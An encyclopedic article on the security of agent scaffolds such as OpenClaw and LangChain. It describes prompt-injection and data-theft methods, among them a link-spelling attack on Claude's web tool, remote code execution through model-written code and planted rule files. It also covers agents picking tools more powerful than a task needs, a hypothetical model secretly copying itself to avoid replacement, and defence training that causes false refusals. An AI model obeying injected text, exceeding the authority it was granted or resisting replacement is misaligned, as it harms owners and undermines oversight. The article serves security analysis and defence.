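# Safety of open-source agent scaffolds built on commercial language models

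## What an agent scaffold is and what it adds to a language model

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a mailbox, save a file or keep notes from one day to the next. An agent scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the software around the model that makes these things possible. It gives the model instructions, tools, memory, and a loop in which it can act over many steps. The model and scaffold together make an AI agent. Most people build a scaffold by adapting an agent framework, a reusable library or product such as LangChain or OpenClaw, with settings and add-ons.

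These two frameworks are open source, so anyone may read, copy and change their code. The language model inside the scaffold, called its base model, usually is not open source. It runs on the computers of a company, the provider, and the scaffold reaches it over the internet through an application programming interface (API). (Researchers who train models often use "base model" for a model that has not yet learned to converse, but the models inside agents already have.) An aligned model is one that its provider has trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, though it may not always do so.

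An agent has at least two makers, who may never have dealt with each other. One company trains and tests the model, and someone else connects it to a program that can run commands on a computer that holds private mail and passwords.

### One task through the loop

Suppose an agent's owner asks it over the chat service Telegram to summarise this morning's mail and file the attachments. OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that spread very quickly in early 2026, is a good example because its maintainers document every stage of handling such a request. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives the sequence as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence.

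The message arrives at the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine and stays connected to chat services. The gateway matches the message to a session, which is a continuing conversation with a saved history, and queues the message so that no session runs two turns at once.

Next the scaffold builds the prompt, the full text the model receives. The owner's sentence is a small part of it and comes after the system prompt, a set of standing instructions. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, one section of the May 2026 version directs the model to act on requests at once and continue until the work is done or blocked. A short safety section reminds it to avoid power-seeking and not to bypass oversight. The scaffold then pastes in up to eight text files from the agent's workspace folder, including its operating instructions, a description of its personality, a profile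 of the user and its long-term memory. It cuts each file at 12,000 characters and the whole set at 60,000, roughly ten thousand English words.

The scaffold sends all of this to the provider and receives the model's reply. For the mail task, the first reply will probably be a tool call, which is a few lines of structured text that name a tool and its arguments, such as a mail program and the instruction to list unread messages. The tool call is only a proposed action, so nothing has happened in the mailbox yet.

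The scaffold checks the arguments against a formal description of what the tool accepts, and any plugin the owner has installed for the purpose can inspect the call and block it. Commands to the operating system also go through a permission check, for which OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five modes. The strictest refuses every command, and the next runs only commands on an approved list. The third asks a person about any command that isn't on the list. The fourth first sends such commands to a reviewer that can allow them, deny them or ask a person. The loosest runs every command without asking. It is the default on an ordinary installation, so the mail program starts without anyone being asked to approve it.

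The tool executor runs the command and captures its output, say twelve senders and subject lines. The scaffold limits the size of that output, saves it to the session's history, adds it to the prompt and calls the model again. The model may reply with a call to read the first message, and later with a call to save an invoice in a folder. With twelve messages and three attachments, the loop can easily repeat a dozen times to produce one answer to the owner's one-sentence request. The run ends when the scaffold has delivered that answer to Telegram. If the model stops without writing an answer, OpenClaw can call it once more with the tools switched off. If a tool has failed permanently, OpenClaw uses this last prompt to tell the model to report the failure.

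Commercial scaffolds follow the same pattern. Anthropic's developer kit for Claude returns the output of each tool to the model in a `UserMessage`, the same type of message that carries what the user types during a task. The text of a stranger's e-mail and the owner's own words thus end up in the same prompt. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone puts text in material the agent reads and the model treats that text as an instruction.

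### The parts and who controls them

| Part | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Reads the prompt and proposes the next step | The provider; the installer picks the model |
| System prompt | Puts standing instructions at the head of every prompt | Maintainers write the fixed sections, the installer fills the workspace files |
| Tool executor | Runs commands, handles files, calls outside services | Maintainers write the code, the installer grants tools and accounts |
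| Permission check | Allows, refuses or refers a command | Maintainers choose the default, the installer can change it |
| Memory files | Carry notes from one session to the next | The installer, and the agent itself |
| Scheduler | Starts work when no message has arrived | Maintainers set the default interval, the installer and the agent write the tasks |
| Network gateway | Receives messages and holds credentials | Maintainers choose the default address, the installer can open it to a network |
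| Skills | Teach the agent particular tasks | Their authors write them, the installer chooses among them |

For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tried to break OpenClaw agents in a two-week laboratory study. The paper divides influence over an agent between the provider, who shapes it through training and system-level constraints, and the owner, who shapes it through instruction files, tool permissions and deployment settings. This division is useful but leaves out the framework's maintainers, who write the fixed part of the system prompt and choose every setting that the owner leaves unchanged. Such a setting is an insecure default if it leaves the system open to misuse unless the person installing the system changes it.

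The agent also has some control. In the setup Shapira and colleagues describe, an OpenClaw agent can rewrite any of its workspace files, including its own operating instructions. A note the model writes after reading a stranger's e-mail can therefore be part of its system prompt the next day.

Most turns of the loop begin with a message from a person, but the scheduler can also start one. By default, it prompts the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist (OpenClaw calls this a heartbeat), and the owner can add jobs for fixed times. During the study, in February 2026, both mechanisms often failed to run. Although the agents ran day and night, they rarely used either mechanism to pursue a goal on their own, even after the software improved. They mostly asked their owners for further instructions and relied on a good deal of human prompting.

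Skills and outside tools add other people's work to an agent. A skill is an add-on containing instructions, and often code, for a particular task. OpenClaw's prompt contains only a list of the available skills with their descriptions and file locations, and the model opens the full instructions when a task needs them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

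People dispute whether the maintainers have chosen good defaults. The maintainers argue in OpenClaw's *Security* that the defaults are conservative because, on a regular installation, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the gateway listens only to programs on its own machine and refuses to listen on a wider address unless a working login protects it. The maintainers list exceptions, including container images (ready-packed copies of the software), which listen on an exposed address.

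The defaults for running commands are looser. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach, and OpenClaw ships with its sandbox off. If the owner switches it on with the standard container settings, commands run without network access, without administrator rights and on a read-only system. Few of these limits would interfere with sorting attachments. Under the principle of least privilege, a program receives only the permissions its present task needs, which for the mail task means access to one mailbox and one folder. Shapira and colleagues note that an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default reach all local files, credentials and services.

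OpenClaw's guidance assumes one trusted operator per gateway and warns against relying on a single gateway to protect people who may be hostile to each other. That assumption is sensible enough for a programmer trying out an assistant on a spare machine. Whether it still fits depends on who installs the software, and the kind of people installing it changed within months.

### From ReAct to OpenClaw

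The loop is older than any of these products. *ReAct*, an October 2022 paper by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, described prompting a model to alternate written reasoning with actions, such as searching Wikipedia, and feeding each result back into the prompt. That same month, Harrison Chase released LangChain, a library of ready-made parts for connecting language models to documents and tools. By April 2023, investors valued his new company at $200 million or more.

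Auto-GPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, removed most of the human turns from the conversation. The user typed a goal, and the program called GPT-4 repeatedly to plan and carry out the next step. It drew a lot of attention but often got stuck repeating the same steps. Later in 2023, OpenAI added function calling to its API, which let models return tool calls in a fixed format, so scaffolds no longer had to extract commands from prose.

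Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic made a trademark complaint, and OpenClaw three days later. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a Spanish user's look back at the first year, attributes its success to price and familiarity. Claude Code and Manus already offered paid agents, but OpenClaw was free and people could talk to it in Telegram or WhatsApp. They still had to pay for the model, through either an API or an existing subscription, though Anthropic later barred the use of Claude subscriptions for this purpose.

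By 2 March 2026 the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub, the site where its developers share the code, and 47,700 forks, which are copies other people make to modify. Stars work like bookmarks, so they measure attention better than use. Other signs point to real use. Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks. Xataka reported that people in Shenzhen queued in March to have OpenClaw installed. That month, the Chinese government moved to restrict it in state agencies and banks.

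Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and works there on personal agents, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*, and an independent foundation took over OpenClaw. Steinberger now recommends using a second agent to grant or withhold the first one's permissions. Xiaomi and LG have built products on OpenClaw. Cochran (2026) calls it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, a post on GitHub's blog.

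Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes to installation, memory, skills, automations and security, among others. According to the documentation from autumn 2026, the default settings still leave the sandbox off and let commands run on the owner's machine without an approval prompt.

An easier installer brings in people who know less about what they are installing. In January, a maintainer known as Shadow had warned on Discord that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who could not run a command line. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* requires some comfort with the terminal, an Anthropic API key and a machine that stays on. These are modest requirements for software that may hold the credentials for someone's accounts. Security researchers had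 found exposed installations and malicious skills well before version 2.0.

### What safety training covers

A provider's safety training makes a model more likely to refuse when a user asks for help with a crime, and it can make the model more cautious about commands that look destructive. Providers also publish their own scaffolds and train recent models to use tools, so these models have some preparation for working as agents. But providers can't train a model on the exact combination of memory files, skills and accounts on one person's computer, because training ends before that installation exists.

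Once the scaffold is installed, the model receives only the prompt. If the prompt names the owner as the sender of a message, the model cannot independently confirm it; Shapira and colleagues therefore insist on separating displayed identity from verified authority. The model also cannot directly detect whether the gateway is open to the internet or whether another program is copying the password file. It could propose a command to find out, but the result would also reach it as text through the scaffold. The provider can screen requests that reach its API, but a request to forward an e-mail may look much the same whether the owner or an intruder initiated it.

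Adding more safety language to the system prompt does not fill this gap. OpenClaw's maintainers call such language "advisory" and direct owners who want enforcement to tool policies, command approvals, sandboxing and lists of permitted contacts. The owner can disable all of these controls.

The safety of an agent therefore depends on both the security of the software and the behaviour of the model inside it. Security concerns what an outsider can do to the system regardless of how the model behaves. A better-trained model would not, for example, stop a stranger from reading the owner's mail through an unprotected gateway. Remote code execution, in which an outsider runs commands of their choice on the machine that hosts the agent, is among the worst outcomes. Publicly known flaws receive a CVE number, which is a public identifier, and usually a CVSS score that rates their severity from 0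 to 10.

Behaviour concerns what the model does when the software works as intended, and whether the model is as safe inside the scaffold as in a plain chat. Some experimenters run the same requests in both settings and compare the refusals. Others attack the complete agent and report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the agent does the harmful thing they test for. A model may obey an instruction hidden in an e-mail and forward the whole mailbox even when the code has no bugs. A software patch can fix a gateway bug that exposes the same mail, but it doesn't change how the model responds to hidden instructions.

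## Arguments from the architecture: why a safe model need not make a safe agent

A model can refuse nearly every harmful request in a chat window and still do harm once someone connects it to a mailbox and a command line. Four arguments from the design of agents support this claim. None depends on a software bug, and each has at least one premise a critic can reasonably reject.

### Authority the text may not show

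Providers developed refusal training for chat, where the harm comes from the text itself. Disinformation is equally harmful whoever asks for it, so a provider can label answers as harmful or harmless and train a model to withhold the harmful ones. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that this method does not carry over to actions.

An action can exercise more authority than the user granted the agent, such as the power to delete every account when the user allowed it to delete only one. Li and Zhao call an action harmful if it exceeds the user's grant or if the instruction behind it came from someone else. A command to delete user 7731 reads the same whether an administrator asked for it or a stranger planted the request in a web page, so training based only on the command's text can't separate the two cases. Refusal is also a crude response, because a safe agent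 would usually do the task with less authority.

They propose action alignment as an alternative standard. An action meets it if it accomplishes what the user intended (competence), uses only authority the user granted (restraint), and is not controlled by an adversary's instructions (resistance). The usual safety score records only whether a model refused malicious requests and complied with benign ones. Two agents that both file an attachment therefore earn the same score, even if one used a tool confined to a single folder and the other used a tool that could change the whole account.

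Li and Zhao support the argument with three studies they co-wrote. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) concerns models fine-tuned to reject prompt injections. In many of the training sets, attacks come late in the prompt, contain particular strings or cover only a few topics, and a model can score well by learning those features. Li and Zhao report that one word typical of attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%. Models also rejected harmless passages up to 90% of the time when the passages came late in the prompt, where a scaffold usually puts tool output.

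In the second study, *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) ran models with this kind of training in an agent loop on 97 benign tasks. Two defences made small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral fail at the first step in roughly half to three quarters of the tasks, before the models had seen any outside text, compared with about 3% without the defences. The undefended Llama model also refused 82.7% of 289 attack prompts, while the two defended versions refused 37.4% and 26.7%.

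These results are weaker than they look. The researchers chose the attack prompts partly to find cases where the undefended model refuses and the defended one complies, so the drop in refusals may not reflect how often this happens with other prompts. One defence slightly raised Mistral's refusal rate, from 12.8% to 18.0%. All the models had seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the commercial models in most agents. A model with a third defence, Meta SecAlign, completed 85.6% of the tasks, almost as many as an undefended model of the same size (86.6%), but it too refused fewer attacks than its own undefended version.

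The third study, *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), involved no defence training or attackers. It asked ten models from spring 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to choose one of 20 skills for a request about e-mail, shopping or files. In a separate test, the models received a skill and chose the tools to carry it out. They failed on 35.5–52.7% of the skill choices and 45.2–66.6% of the tool choices, mostly by choosing more powerful options than the task needed. The scoring is strict, counting any tool outside the reference set as excess. The models also only named tools without running them, and the skill-choice prompt didn't ask for the least powerful option.

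*FORTIS* is also a problem for the argument it is meant to support. In the tool test, each model's prompt included the full skill document, which stated the skill's limits in plain language, and the models exceeded those limits anyway. Missing information therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The strongest objection is that the text a model reads often does show what the user has allowed. A user who asks for a summary and some filing has not asked the agent to forward the mailbox. Li and Zhao establish that the text of an action does not alone determine whether it is harmful, but a model also reads the prompt, and a scaffold can write the user's permissions and the source of each passage into it. Training on such prompts might teach a model restraint but would not guarantee it, because the prompt can be wrong or forged, and users leave many limits unstated.

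Li and Zhao propose putting the limit outside the model, in a mechanical check that compares each proposed action with the permissions granted to the agent. Someone must still write those permissions down, and Li and Zhao list how to do this for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem. Their argument still supports the more modest conclusion that a model's own reading of its limits shouldn't be the only thing that enforces them.

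### A stranger's words and the owner's permissions

Trusted programs that act for other people caused problems long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at the time-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to update the system's billing file. Ordinary users did not, but they could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output. University of Texas lecture slides of the same name explain that if a user chose the billing file, the operating system would confirm that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the bills. Every permission worked as set, but the compiler held authority from both the system and the user, and nothing in the request specified which one applied.

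An agent is in much the same position as the compiler, since it holds its owner's permissions and reads text from strangers. The compiler at least received the file name in a separate field, whereas the model receives everything in one prompt. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions in whatever they read and can't reliably rank those instructions by where they came from. Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command.

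Simon Willison identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A single e-mail tool can meet all three, since it opens private messages, receives mail from anyone and sends replies. One MCP tool for GitHub also met them, because it could read public issues filed by strangers, open private code and publish that code in a pull request.

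Willison's remedy is to remove one condition, usually the agent's ability to send data out. This is hard because even loading an image or following a link can send data. Anthropic had restricted Claude's web tool mainly to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Ayush Paul exploited this exception in an attack that Willison describes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Paul's website offered a link for each letter of the alphabet and asked visiting AI assistants to spell out their user's name by following the links. He obtained a user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic fixed the vulnerability.

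The three conditions apply only to theft. An agent that can't send anything out may still delete files on a stranger's instructions or give its owner a false summary. The confused-deputy argument covers those harms as well.

A critic can answer that the compiler could not judge the user's intentions, while a language model may well notice that an e-mail asking for password resets is suspicious. Recent models, with help from their scaffolds, seem to have become much better at this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an automated check that reviews each action of the company's programming agent and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in this mode.

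That is a strong result, although 72 scenarios without a success are compatible with a success rate of about 4% on similar scenarios. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that usually succeeded. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger's samples were as small as five runs. The premise that models can't tell instructions from data now looks too strong, but the argument still holds if they sometimes fail to do so and an attacker can search for the failures.

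### From one scaffold to another

Even a sound safety test covers a model in a particular setting, and users may run the model in a very different one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, examine tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. One such test casts the model as a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose the child to something lethal. Judging agents by these answers requires assuming that the answers generalise to the model's behaviour inside a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this assumption scaffold-generalisation and doubt it because the two settings differ in inputs, outputs, interaction and internal processing.

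They illustrate the difference in inputs with a model that its company is about to replace. A questionnaire would explain the situation in a few sentences and ask whether the model would secretly copy itself. A working agent would find the news in one e-mail among lunch plans, office chat and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would ask it the question. It would also respond through many small commands, each of which might look harmless, instead of picking an option from a list. As it worked, it would see the results and adjust, while the scaffold prompted it to plan and supplied notes from earlier sessions.

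Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young extend the point from testing to training. Standard alignment methods mostly reward a model for giving the better of two short answers to a short prompt, so good behaviour has to generalise from these short exchanges to long runs with tools. Training inside one scaffold may not be enough, because the behaviour must also carry over to other scaffolds.

Scaffolds affect what models can do. In one experiment that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite, a simple scaffold raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. But a more capable agent is not necessarily more likely to comply with harmful requests. Studies in which the same model refuses such requests in chat but complies as an agent are more direct evidence that a safe model need not make a safe agent.

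*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers on the uses, threats and defences of agents. About half of the attacks it covers are specific to agents, so a chat test would miss them. About two in five either carry over from the language model unchanged, in which case a chat test is still informative, or become stronger in the scaffold. These proportions describe what researchers have studied, which may differ from what attackers do.

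The argument shows that safety might fail to transfer, but it is not evidence that it usually does. Providers now train their models in tool use, which should narrow the gap between model safety and agent safety. Extra processing can also help. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a training method that has models reason through written safety rules before answering, which made them more resistant to jailbreak attempts. Both authors concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the size of the gap is unknown.

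The same reasoning applies to tests of agents. A good result for a model in OpenClaw with three tools may not hold in a LangChain program with thirty, or in OpenClaw after the owner has changed the permissions. Anyone making a safety claim about an agent should therefore specify the model, the scaffold and the settings.

### How small risks accumulate

A chat user usually reads an answer before acting on it, but an agent may act dozens of times before anyone looks. If each step independently has a probability *p* of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful step in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over 100 steps, a 1% risk per step gives about a 63% chance of at least one harmful step, and a 0.1% risk gives about 10%. Keeping the total risk to 1% over 100 steps requires a risk of about one in 10,000 per step. OpenClaw's half-hourly heartbeat alone, if it runs on schedule, starts 100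 turns in just over two days.

The 1% is an illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. If the risk is concentrated in a few tasks, the formula overstates the danger. A model that does harm at every step of one task in a hundred, and never in the others, still has an average risk of 1% per step, but only 1% of its runs go wrong. Errors often cluster like this. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao found that when a model in an agent loop wrongly refused a harmless step, it tended to fail the same way on each retry until it ran out of steps.

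The formula understates the danger if the risk grows during a run. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which models made more mistakes once their earlier replies contained errors. They also cite attacks that work better over long conversations because the attacker can adapt to each reply. An agent with a 1% risk on a fresh prompt may have a much higher one after making errors over forty steps, or after a false note is saved to its memory files.

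The combined estimate in *FORTIS* depends heavily on the assumption that success at choosing skills is independent of success at choosing tools. Li and colleagues multiply the rates of exactly right choices at the two stages to estimate how often a model would get both right. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the ten models, 54.8% for skills times 26.1% for tools gives 14.3%. They call this an optimistic upper bound, but the true figure could be as high as 26.1% if the same requests are easy at both stages. The test can't show whether they are, because it used different requests for each stage.

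The best reply to the accumulation argument is that a scaffold, unlike a bare model, can include a permission check that lowers the risk at every step. Automated checks may catch more dangerous actions than people do. In an Anthropic study that Willison reports, 1,053 paid testers were each asked partway through a session to approve one clearly dangerous action, and only 13.6% refused. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those actions.

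Willison accepts that this helps with accidents, but not that it provides security. He considers even 99% a failing grade in security because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and keep using it. The formula assumes that harmful steps occur by chance, which is not true when an attacker causes them deliberately.

### Predictions that experiments can check

If agents overstep mainly because they lack information about their authority, stating the user's limits plainly in the prompt should prevent most overstepping. If they continue to overstep, the likelier cause is how models weigh the instructions they read, and a mechanical check should help far more than clearer wording. Li and Zhao also claim, more boldly, that defence training can make a model less safe and that no training on inputs and outputs can instil restraint. A model that learned restraint in training and kept it with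 unfamiliar tools and permissions would refute the second claim.

The confused-deputy argument implies that attackers who can adapt will eventually steal data from an agent that meets all three of Willison's conditions, whichever model it uses. Closing every channel through which the agent can send data out should stop the theft even when the model obeys the attacker, but it should not prevent deleted files or false summaries. If skilled attackers repeatedly failed to steal data from an agent that meets all three conditions, that would count against the argument.

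If scaffold-generalisation fails, the same model should refuse the same requests at different rates in different scaffolds, and how models rank on questionnaires should be a poor guide to how they rank as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose validating the tests by training some models to misbehave and checking whether the tests catch them in a range of scaffolds and situations.

To test how risk accumulates, experimenters could measure the risk of single steps and compare the number of harmful long runs with the number the formula predicts. Fewer than predicted would mean that the risk is concentrated in certain tasks, and more would mean that it grows as a run goes on. The short and long tasks would have to be equally difficult, because otherwise difficulty rather than length could explain the result.

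## Audits of source code: frameworks and the skills they load

Security researchers who read the code of open-source scaffolds repeatedly find programs that pass text from a language model, without adequate checks, to a function that runs code, queries a database or opens a file. Researchers call such a function a sink. Programmers have long known to check untrusted input before it reaches a sink, but it is easy to forget that a model's reply can contain such input.

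### From a maths question to a running program

LLMMathChain, a ready-made LangChain component, answered maths questions by having the model write a calculation and the computer carry it out. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide to risks for companies and public authorities, describes a web application that works the same way. The user types a problem in ordinary language, and the application sends it to the model in a prompt. The model replies with a few lines of code meant to solve it, and the application runs the code and shows the user the answer.

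Nothing in this sequence ensures that the code only does arithmetic. A user can word the "problem" so that the model writes code to encrypt a connected database or copy its contents, and the application will run it. LLMMathChain passed the model's text to a Python function that executes any code it receives with the permissions of the surrounding program, so anyone who could send the chain a question could attempt remote code execution. The flaw, CVE-2023-29374, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and LangChain has since patched it. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) lists a similar 2023 flaw with the same score in PALChain, another LangChain component.

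If a program runs whatever code the model writes, its only protection is that a well-aligned model may refuse to write harmful code, and an attacker can reword the request until the model complies. The attacker does not have to be the user, since a prompt injection in an e-mail or web page can make the model write the same code. A programmer can remove this dependence on the model's refusal by passing its text to a calculator that accepts only numbers and operators, or by running the code in a sandbox.

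### How often model output is the problem

Systematic searches for this flaw began with *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2024), by Tong Liu and colleagues. Their tool, LLMSmith, uses static analysis, examining source code without running it, according to *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models. Before the study's final version, the researchers had found 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023). Twelve allowed remote code execution, and the other let an attacker read and write files. The researchers had also tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable, 16 to remote code execution and one to SQL injection. An attacker could exploit these flaws through prompt injection alone.

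One in three applications was vulnerable, a high share that may not hold for applications in general, since researchers searching for a flaw tend to look where they expect to find it. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) has a broader scope and catalogues 221 vulnerabilities of 60 types in 50 agent applications. A catalogue like this includes both flaws that involve the model and flaws that merely occur in the same software.

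Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, tried to separate the two. They took 230 open-source components listed by Huntr, a platform that pays people to find bugs in AI software, and collected 2,888 known vulnerabilities in them from three public databases. Five security researchers worked out how an attacker would exploit each vulnerability. Only 41, or 1.4%, needed a language model at some step of the attack. In an earlier collection of 1,229 vulnerabilities, 11 did.

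In 20 of the 41 cases the program ran code or expressions that the model had written, and in seven it ran database queries. In another seven, the model chose a tool or its arguments for an action with special permissions. In the remaining seven, the program displayed or interpreted the model's output unsafely. In Langroid, another agent framework, for example, an attacker could get the model to put a malicious expression in one field of a query plan, and the program would evaluate it.

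Although the 41 are few, just over half have the top severity rating, "critical". That share is clearly higher than for other flaws, though the paper's abstract and results section differ on how much higher. The true number may be somewhat larger than 41, because Ma and colleagues left out cases where the evidence was unclear. Even so, most vulnerabilities in this software are ordinary programming errors that an attacker can exploit without involving the model. One common type is path traversal, in which a request for a file in one folder reaches files in another.

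Flaws that involve the model are hard to repair because the feature's purpose is often to run what the model writes. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair agent and language model on their collection of flaws. The success rate was on average 10.8% lower for flaws that involve a model than for conventional ones. Most of the patches they analysed passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both.

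### Coding agents and the projects they open

An attacker can combine several small weaknesses that look harmless individually. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for such combinations in eight widely used coding agents, five of them open source. They withheld the products' names because they were still reporting the problems to the vendors. They recorded the messages between each agent and its model, read the source code where it was public, and reverse-engineered much of the rest. Two products kept part of their code on the vendor's servers, so for those parts the researchers relied on watching what the agent did.

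They found 15 security issues. By combining them, they ran commands of their choice on the user's machine through five of the eight agents. Through four, they could also take data from anywhere on the machine. The attacks worked with the agents' default settings and without user approval.

An attacker can target a coding agent through its rule files, which tell the agent how to behave in a particular project. All eight agents keep these files in the project folder and add their contents to the prompt, and seven do so without notifying the user. A programmer who downloads somebody else's project may thus also download instructions for their own agent. Three of the agents can also keep a memory file. Two store it outside the project folder, where an attacker who controls the project can't change it, but the third stores it inside.

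This attack assumes that the user opens a hostile project, which can be dangerous even without an agent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and also consider weaker attackers, who control only a single file or a web page the agent reads. Every agent had at least one opening that let an outsider plant instructions. The sample included closed products, so the problem is not limited to open source, though public code made it easier to study.

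Some agents filter commands before passing them to the shell, the program that runs them. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the firm Adversa AI surveyed these agents and found that the filters of all but one interpreted commands differently from the shell.

### Scanning OpenClaw for known flaws

OpenClaw's project page on GitHub listed 602 security advisories from 31 January to 15 May 2026, almost six a day. An advisory is a public notice of a flaw, usually with the version that fixes it. The number is high partly because many people were looking for flaws. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the advisories to test whether an automatic scanner could have caught the flaws.

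Zhang and colleagues recovered the faulty code for 446 advisories. (In an appendix, they report only 365 advisories with a link to a fix, and they do not explain the difference.) Of the 446, 12 were rated critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The largest group was the 77 bypasses of permission checks. Another 31 were path traversals, and 30 were command injections, in which outside text becomes part of a command to the operating system.

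The researchers started with two established scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep checks code against written patterns. CodeQL turns a program into a database that an auditor can query, for instance to find every function that opens a file without calling a particular check. Both come with rules mostly for ordinary web applications. The researchers' ClawAudit adds 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries for agents. One rule flags places where a scaffold copies a folder's name into the system prompt without cleaning it, because whoever names the folder could then write instructions to the model.

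The researchers wrote the ClawAudit rules from 229 advisories published before 1 April and tested them once on the 217 published later, to avoid testing the rules on the examples used to write them. They measured recall, the share of known flaws that a scanner flags. With its own rules, Semgrep flagged 47 of the 217 (21.7%). Adding the ClawAudit rules raised this to 145 (66.8%). CodeQL went from 30 (13.8%) to 163 (75.1%). Recall was much the same on the older advisories, so the rules did not just fit those examples. The largest gains came with flaws that follow a recognisable pattern in the code. For example, an attacker can sometimes plant a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, to make a program access files outside the folder it should stay in. Semgrep flagged none of the 15 advisories about this in the full collection with its own rules, and 13 with the ClawAudit rules added.

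These figures come from a lenient test. The researchers counted a flaw as found if the scanner raised at least one alarm anywhere in the files that the maintainers later changed to fix it, and they gave the scanner only those files to search. A scanner that raised an alarm in every file would have scored 100%, and the test included no harmless files to reveal false alarms. The gains show that the new rules raise alarms in many more of the right files, which is useful to an auditor but easier than finding the flaw itself.

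Zhang and colleagues scanned all 16,433 code files in OpenClaw as it stood on 5 June 2026. Semgrep with the new rules raised 3,473 alarms, and CodeQL raised 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 alarms from each tool and judged three of each 25 to be real, a precision (the share of alarms that are real) of 12%. At that rate, an auditor would have to read about eight alarms to find one worth pursuing.

Even this share may be too high. The reviewer counted an alarm as real if the code matched the pattern in the rule, whether or not anyone could exploit it. The sample was also spread across the rules, and it contained no real alarms from the rules that produced the most alarms, so checking all 7,229 might well give a lower share.

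Most of the false alarms have simple causes. Many rules flag a variable because its name suggests that an outsider controls its contents, so they may flag `filename` even when its value comes from the owner's own settings. The rules also look for a safety check near the dangerous operation, but programmers often put such checks in another file. Stricter rules would raise fewer false alarms but miss more flaws. The six real findings all came from narrow rules, so an auditor with little time could start with those.

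Some flaws have no distinctive code pattern for a rule to match. For example, a list of forbidden commands that lacks one entry looks the same in code as a complete list. Even with ClawAudit, Semgrep flagged only 37.5% of the advisories about incomplete lists, and CodeQL flagged 50%. Finding the rest requires someone who knows what the list should contain.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can exploit an agent through its code even if the model refuses every dangerous request. In one of their three examples, OpenClaw copied a Telegram address, which can contain a secret key, into an error message without any involvement from the model. In the other two, a folder name appears in the system prompt, and part of a web request ends up in logs the model may read. The harm in these two cases depends on how the model responds, but the code has made a stranger's words look more trustworthy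 than they are. Better software would help in all three cases, and a more cautious model might also help in the last two.

### Which flaws an attacker can reach

A dangerous line of code is harmless if no outsider's text reaches it. Static analysis is poor at determining whether any does, particularly in an agent, where the model decides during the run which tools to call. Agent Audit, a static analysis tool built by Zhang, Nian and Zhao, found 40 of the 42 known flaws in their own benchmark of 22 code samples and raised six false alarms, while Semgrep found ten of the flaws. But when Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, later ran Agent Audit on Langflow, an open-source program for building agents, they could not confirm any of its findings. Its false alarms there included dummy passwords in test files.

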